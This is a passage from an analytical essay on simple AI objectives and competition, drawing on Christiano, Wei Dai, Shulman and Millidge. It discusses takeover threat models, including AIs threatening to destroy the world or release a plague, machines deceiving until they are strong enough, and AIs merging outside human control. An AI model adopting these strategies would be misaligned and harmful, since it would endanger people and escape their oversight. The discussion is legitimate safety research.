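These formulas also reward a different kind of novelty from the kind people want when they are bored. Changing the color of a few pixels doesn't make a video game new, and a new encryption key doesn't make the next billion encrypted digits more interesting than the last billion. People want new things that are worth understanding, and they don't get bored with breathing or with their friends.

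An agent that explores only as a means to its goal will stop once further searching is unlikely to be worth the resources, and then repeat the best method it has found. *Value is Fragile* makes this point in answer to the argument that any capable agent will develop something like boredom, because an agent that never explores misses better ways to reach its goal. An information seeker avoids repeating one method forever for as long as it has something to learn. That is a real advantage over a paperclip maximizer, but novelty alone doesn't ensure that anyone exists to enjoy it.

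People who reject the fragility argument therefore still have reason to worry. A future with only knowledge would keep just one part of what people care about if values add up, and might lose even that part if, as Moore believed, knowledge is valuable mainly as part of somebody's experience.

### Sums, products and constraints

Since each objective leaves so much out, a designer might combine several of them. The simplest mixture is a weighted sum:

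U = a × information gain + b × empowerment + c × logical depth.

The designer has to choose the weights. With equal weights, the agent practically ignores knowledge, because 10 bits of information are negligible next to the 8 trillion bits of empowerment from a one-terabyte disk. If the designer makes each bit of information count a trillion times as much, the 10 bits outweigh the disk until the agent builds a second one.

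Adding the scores also favors extremes. Suppose an agent has 12 units of resources, and each unit spent on knowledge, options or complexity earns one point for that good. Every way of dividing the resources gives a total of 12, so if one good becomes even slightly easier to produce, the agent will spend everything on it. Multiplying the scores prevents this. An even division gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, while spending 10 units on one good and 1 on each of the others gives only 10. Multiplication is a mathematical version of what Hurka calls well-roundedness, the view that a life with a variety of goods is better than one that specializes.

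Neither method helps with the main difficulty, which is that a society with nobody in it can have all three of these goods: vast archives, great control over matter and very deep structures. A balanced mixture of them can therefore still leave nobody to benefit. The mixture does stay fairly simple, since three formulas and three weights take up little more space than one formula.

A more promising approach is to count one good only when it accompanies another. John Stuart Mill's theory of higher pleasures works this way. As Hurka interprets it, reading poetry has little value without pleasure, and pleasure has little value without a worthwhile activity, but enjoying poetry is very good. An agent could similarly count knowledge only if somebody enjoys understanding it. This would rule out the archive without readers, but the agent might then create billions of simple minds that delight in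 random digits. To prevent that, the designer has to specify which knowledge is worth enjoying, and this makes the goal longer again.

Another approach is to keep the compact objective but forbid the agent to harm people. Hurka describes the view that the duty not to destroy good things is separate from the duty to promote them, and stronger. This view explains why many people think it wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five. Under such a constraint, the agent would reject any plan that kills or injures people, however much it could learn from the plan.

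Nearly every action carries some risk of killing someone, so an absolute ban on that risk would stop the agent from doing almost anything. If the agent may take any action with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, and it takes a million actions per second just below that limit, it will kill someone about every 17 minutes on average. The designer therefore has to limit the total risk across all actions. The designer must also decide whether the ban covers simulated minds, and whether the agent may confine people, deceive them or persuade them to have no children.

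With a constraint that settled all this, humanity could live well on a protected Earth while the agent turned distant stars into telescopes. But nearly all the value in that future would come from the constraint rather than from any mixture of knowledge, options and complexity, and the constraint would need definitions of a person, of harm and of what it means to cause harm.

The shortest mixture that deals with both empty worlds and suffering is probably knowledge plus pleasure minus pain. Ross would object that it leaves out virtue and justice, and that it would let the agent torture one person if others enjoyed the results enough. It would still be much better than any of the six objectives alone, because the agent would have reason to create happy minds and not to hurt them. Hurka finds no persuasive rationale for preferring theories of value with only a few goods, and doubts that one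 principle can explain both why knowledge is good and why pain is bad. So the objective needs separate terms for pleasure and pain, which bring back hedonism's old problem of specifying who feels what, and how much.

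## Does a simple objective help an agent compete?

A bad future could still happen if the agents that want it outgrow the others. Suppose many AIs, or groups of people with AIs, compete for energy, matter and territory. The hypothesis is that agents with short, measurable goals have an edge, so these goals spread whether or not they are good.

An agent with a simple goal might gain a competitive edge from the goal's simplicity or from what the goal tells it to do. "Make paperclips" is simple, but an agent with this goal eventually makes paperclips from steel that a rival would use to build factories. "Expand as fast as possible" is just as simple and doesn't divert steel from growth. Simple objectives have an advantage as a class only if simplicity itself helps.

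### How brevity might help

A growing agent has to delegate. If each level of a hierarchy loses 2 percent of a complicated goal when passing it on, only 82 percent is left after ten levels. This problem is one reason human organizations use simple targets such as sales. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, worries that large groups of people may work much better when they pursue something like a short-term metric, and that society could end up serving such metrics. He worries less about this than about AI, because institutions are still weak compared with the people in them. Companies, for example, pass most of their gains to employees and shareholders.

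A digital agent can delegate work to copies of itself instead of explaining its values to other agents, and it can copy complex values as exactly as simple ones. Suppose its values take up a gigabyte and the rest of its program 10 terabytes. Replacing the values with a one-line goal would make each copy only 0.01 percent smaller. To catch errors, the agent can attach a 256-bit fingerprint of the whole file, which a damaged copy would have about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of matching. The LessWrong writer Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of one AI could run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now. This could work even without an explicit utility function, for instance if all the copies served the same person. Anyone who can copy agents can therefore gain from delegation, whatever the agents' values are.

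Some simple objectives put an agent in conflict with its own copies. Each copy of an empowerment maximizer wants control for itself, so the copies become rivals as soon as they separate. Two copies of an agent that wants children to be healthy don't have this conflict, because they want the same outcome. A designer can prevent the rivalry between empowerment maximizers by making their goal control by the whole group, but then has to define who belongs to the group.

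Fingerprints don't help when an agent builds a new kind of machine and needs to know whether it shares the agent's goal. If the goal is measurable, the agent can count how much territory or information the machine brings in, but this only checks results. A machine with a different goal has reason to deliver good results until it is strong enough to stop. A short goal would help if inspectors could read a machine's goal from its internal workings and found short goals easier to read. In a talk on competition among AIs, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren Millidge (2026) speculates that AIs might read each other's minds well enough to make deception very hard. If they could, they could probably check long goals too, and a short goal would only save them some time.

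Brevity has a better chance of mattering when agents make agreements. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai suggests that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could build a single successor that maximizes

U = 0.5 × paperclips + 0.5 × staples,

and would then need no courts or armies to keep the peace between them. Wei Dai concludes that an AI must be able to merge if it is to stay competitive. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't.

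Christiano also thinks that AIs could form coalitions more easily if their goals were easy to state formally. AIs with 1 percent of the world's resources might then work together very efficiently, while people with the other 99 percent could not form 99 equally efficient coalitions. He thinks people have reasonable substitutes, such as dividing what a joint project produces, voting on how to use it, or holding a lottery for control. But a lottery suits some goals better than others. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible loses nothing on average if it bets half a galaxy on a coin toss to win the other half. Most people would find that bet terrible, since a second half-galaxy would add little to their lives and losing the first could kill them. Christiano's lottery is less harsh because people could agree beforehand on what the winner must do.

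Merging also requires each AI to prove what its utility function is. That may be impossible if the goal is spread across a neural network and has no separate description. An AI built around an explicit formula would have an advantage here, as long as the formula is fully specified.

On the other hand, Millidge points out that single-minded agents have less to trade. Two groups that value forests and harbors in different proportions can both gain by swapping, but two agents that want to control as much matter as possible can only divide it, though doing so peacefully still spares them the losses of a war.

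An agent with a fixed formula also doesn't have to work out what it wants. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, and they can be talked into things while they decide. If an AI's goal is to do whatever a certain person wants, a rival can attack it by changing that person's mind. Christiano notes that people could defend themselves by avoiding uncontrolled conversations, but that many would not accept living that way.

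However, people can compete before they finish thinking, by gathering resources that are useful for almost any purpose and deciding later how to use them. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai doubts that an AI can do this well while respecting its user's current wishes. He compares the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player sees the program taking better positions but can only respond by handing every move to another program that simply plays to win. Christiano answers that an AI can look for strategies that help with many long-term goals without knowing which one its user will finally choose. If he is right, an AI with undecided users can adopt "gain influence that they can use later" as an instrumental goal. That goal is short and clear enough to plan with, and the users keep their complicated values.

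Resistance to drift is the weakest of the possible advantages. A simple objective would have this advantage only if short goals changed less than long ones over many generations. Christiano calls changing values the most important way groups have failed to keep their influence in the past. But a digital agent, unlike a human parent, can copy its values into its descendants and check the result. Learning can still change what a goal refers to, as in de Blanc's ontological crises, but this can happen to short goals too. If goals did drift, competition would favor any change that led an agent to devote fewer resources to things other than growth, so the descendants of a complexity maximizer would gradually produce less complexity.

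Short goals might also spread among people before any AI pursues them. Christiano's example is an ideology of maximizing the complexity of the universe, which might be easier to persuade people of than subtler values. People with subtler values can't copy that advantage. This is plausible, since slogans spread more easily than treatises. But the slogan would spread without a definition of complexity, so its followers could measure complexity differently and build very different machines.

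### Copying a rival's strategy

The strategy-stealing argument implies that an agent's goals need not determine how well it competes. It is named after the idea in game theory that a player can sometimes use the strategy an opponent would have used. Christiano argues that for any strategy an AI with the wrong values could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people could use a matching one to gain about as much influence, and could decide later how to use it.

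Suppose such an AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent, divided into 99 groups that are each as effective as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep 99 percent. If the AI grows by building mines and factories, the people's AIs can do the same and pay the profits to the people.

The argument requires that people have AIs that are as capable as the rival and actually serve them. Christiano considers this the condition most likely to fail. The symmetry argument, which he takes from Jessica Taylor, also assumes a contest over a fixed total, so it doesn't cover threats to destroy things. A faction with 1 percent of the total might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the other 99 percent can't copy that strategy. An AI that doesn't need living people can also threaten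 them with a plague.

People also want to enjoy some of their resources now. If the AI invests everything while people invest only a tenth, people invest 9.9 units for every unit the AI invests, and the AI's share of future influence rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Christiano thinks a majority could recover some of this loss, for example by taxing savers. He concludes that strategy-stealing isn't strictly true but is close enough to use as a starting point. He also notes that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority, so it doesn't have to copy that minority.

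Most of these exceptions have little to do with how short the objective is. The threat to destroy the world, for example, works best for an agent that doesn't mind carrying it out, but an information seeker or an empowerment maximizer would lose everything it could still learn or control.

### Expanding first and spending later

Carl Shulman applies similar reasoning to the settlement of space. He imagines two civilizations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then use their resources for happy lives.

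The Eudaimonians' probes wouldn't have to carry people, only the same engines, factories and navigation data as the Locusts' probes, plus instructions for what to do afterward. Shulman suggests that these instructions might add a billionth to the stored data and reduce the probe's speed by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts. The instructions could even be to wait for later orders, so the Eudaimonians could keep thinking about what they wanted.

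A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the speed difference. Suppose the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the slower one ends up inside a sphere with a radius of

10k / (1 − k²) light-years,

where k is its speed divided by the faster one's. If it is 1 percent slower, the radius is about 500 light-years and the faster civilization gets everything outside. If it is a trillionth slower, the radius is about 5 trillion light-years. That is far more than either could ever reach, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of range.

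The Eudaimonians would be at a greater disadvantage if speed required enormous waste. The Locusts would burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner, while the Eudaimonians would want to keep some for later. Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians would also accept such waste early on, when a little extra speed wins many more galaxies. They would stop when few unclaimed galaxies were left, if they were safe from attack by then. If attacking a star system is easier than defending it, they may never be able to stop building weapons.

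### Small differences in growth

Suppose two factions start with equal resources and reinvest everything they produce, which lets them grow at 10 percent a year. If one faction spends 1 percent of its annual surplus on something that doesn't help it grow, its growth rate falls to 9.9 percent. After t years, the ratio between them is

(1.10 / 1.099)ᵗ.

| Years | Faster faction's lead | Slower faction's share of the total |
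|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 to 1 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 to 1 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 94 to 1 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 8,900 to 1 | 0.01% |

After 1,000 years the slower faction is clearly behind but still has more than a quarter of everything. After 10,000 years its share is negligible. A temporary expense has a much smaller effect. If the slower faction spends 1 percent on working out its values for a century and then reinvests everything, it stays about 9 percent behind its rival forever.

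No faction could grow at 10 percent a year for 10,000 years. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. At 10 percent a year, civilization would use all of the Sun's output in about 320 years, and the faster faction would by then lead by only 1.3 to 1. After that, the speed of light limits growth. The volume a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so after 1,000 years of travel it grows by at most 0.3 percent a year. Small differences in growth therefore have much less time to accumulate than the table suggests, unless the larger faction can use its lead to conquer the smaller one.

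An early settlement would limit the gap further. If the factions agreed after 100 years to freeze their shares, the slower one would keep 48 percent. But a faction that values growth for its own sake has no reason to agree unless the others can force it to. The others would also have to stop new factions of this kind from appearing.

A settlement could also lock in bad values. MacAskill (2025), in the essay series *Better Futures*, argues that a future close to the best possible is fragile. If so, an agreement that dictated what each faction must do with its share could preserve a serious mistake forever. An agreement that only protected each share from conquest would also end the race, but would leave people free to change their minds.

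### What each objective costs its holder

The table compares what agents with the six objectives would spend on things that don't help them compete, and shows whether they could follow Shulman's advice to put that spending off.

| Objective | Spending that doesn't help in competition | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Little, unless the agent counts control over things like rewritable disks | Little to put off |
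| Information gain | Experiments whose results have no further use | Mostly, though some evidence disappears in the meantime |
| Compression progress | Encrypted streams and the memory to store them | Yes, if the agent builds faster inputs first |
| Causal path entropy | Sources of randomness | Only with a long horizon |
| Logical depth | Very long calculations | Partly, because depth takes computing time |
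| Human empowerment | Protecting people and giving them options | Protection can't wait, but many of the options can |

Of the three objectives, maximizing one's own control comes closest to what competition rewards. An empowerment maximizer has no other purpose that would compete for its resources. But not all control helps an agent compete. For example, a trillion bits of control over a disk don't help to defend a factory. An empowerment maximizer may also be reluctant to make binding promises because they remove options, even though they can win it allies. With a long enough planning horizon, it would make a promise that brought it more control later.

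Curiosity helps an agent compete as long as its experiments gain more resources than they use. An agent whose final goal is knowledge keeps experimenting past that point. If it uses 5 percent of its surplus on experiments that don't help it compete, it grows at 9.5 percent a year, and a rival that started at the same size and grows at 10 percent is 95 times larger after 1,000 years. The knowledge seeker could avoid falling behind by postponing those experiments until the competition is over, since most questions will still be open then. If it ran out of things to learn, it would also have no reason to defend what it owns.

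A complexity maximizer has to turn some of its resources into products. It can build computers first and run its calculations later, but adding machines doesn't speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. The longer it waits, the less depth it can produce before its energy runs out.

An AI that serves human options has to keep people alive while it competes, but this sets it back less if it takes a fixed amount of resources each year rather than a fixed percentage. Suppose the AI starts with 100 units of resources, grows at 10 percent a year and uses 1 unit a year to protect people. In the long run it has 90 percent of the resources it would otherwise have had, and that share falls no further. The AI would lose much more if the resources needed to protect people grew as fast as it did, for instance because the population grew at the same rate.

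The greater danger is that rivals could threaten the people. Christiano discusses a last resort, which is to store humans and revive them later. He thinks it would work, though most people would hate it, and he considers it very unlikely to be needed.

### Evidence from natural competition

Living things have competed for resources for billions of years without all settling on one simple way of life. Millidge gives the example of plankton, which live in much the same water and compete fiercely for sunlight, yet include many species. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for another, and each new species creates opportunities for others. When one species becomes very common, its rivals gain more by specializing in ways to beat it.

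Millidge argues that human values came from the same kind of competition. Friendship and kindness helped people cooperate, anger helped them punish cheats, and play and curiosity helped them learn. He thinks competing AIs might develop something similar if they had roughly equal power, met repeatedly, remembered one another and could gain by cooperating. Their computing power would also have to be limited, because an AI that could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it wouldn't need a general rule against stealing.

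Evolution produced people, who want many things, and this is good evidence that competition doesn't always favor simple goals. But animals can't copy a trained mind, merge with a rival or prove what they want, so evolution hasn't been a test of the advantages that a simple goal might give an AI. Millidge himself lists merging and large gaps in power among the things that could prevent AIs from developing humanlike values.

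A commenter on the LessWrong version of the talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values* denies that competition among advanced AIs would most favor affection, play and curiosity. The commenter sees similar wishful thinking in Schmidhuber's proposal, citing the encryption objection to it. Curiosity may have been the best way to explore that evolution found for animals, but an AI that could calculate the value of each experiment might not need it.
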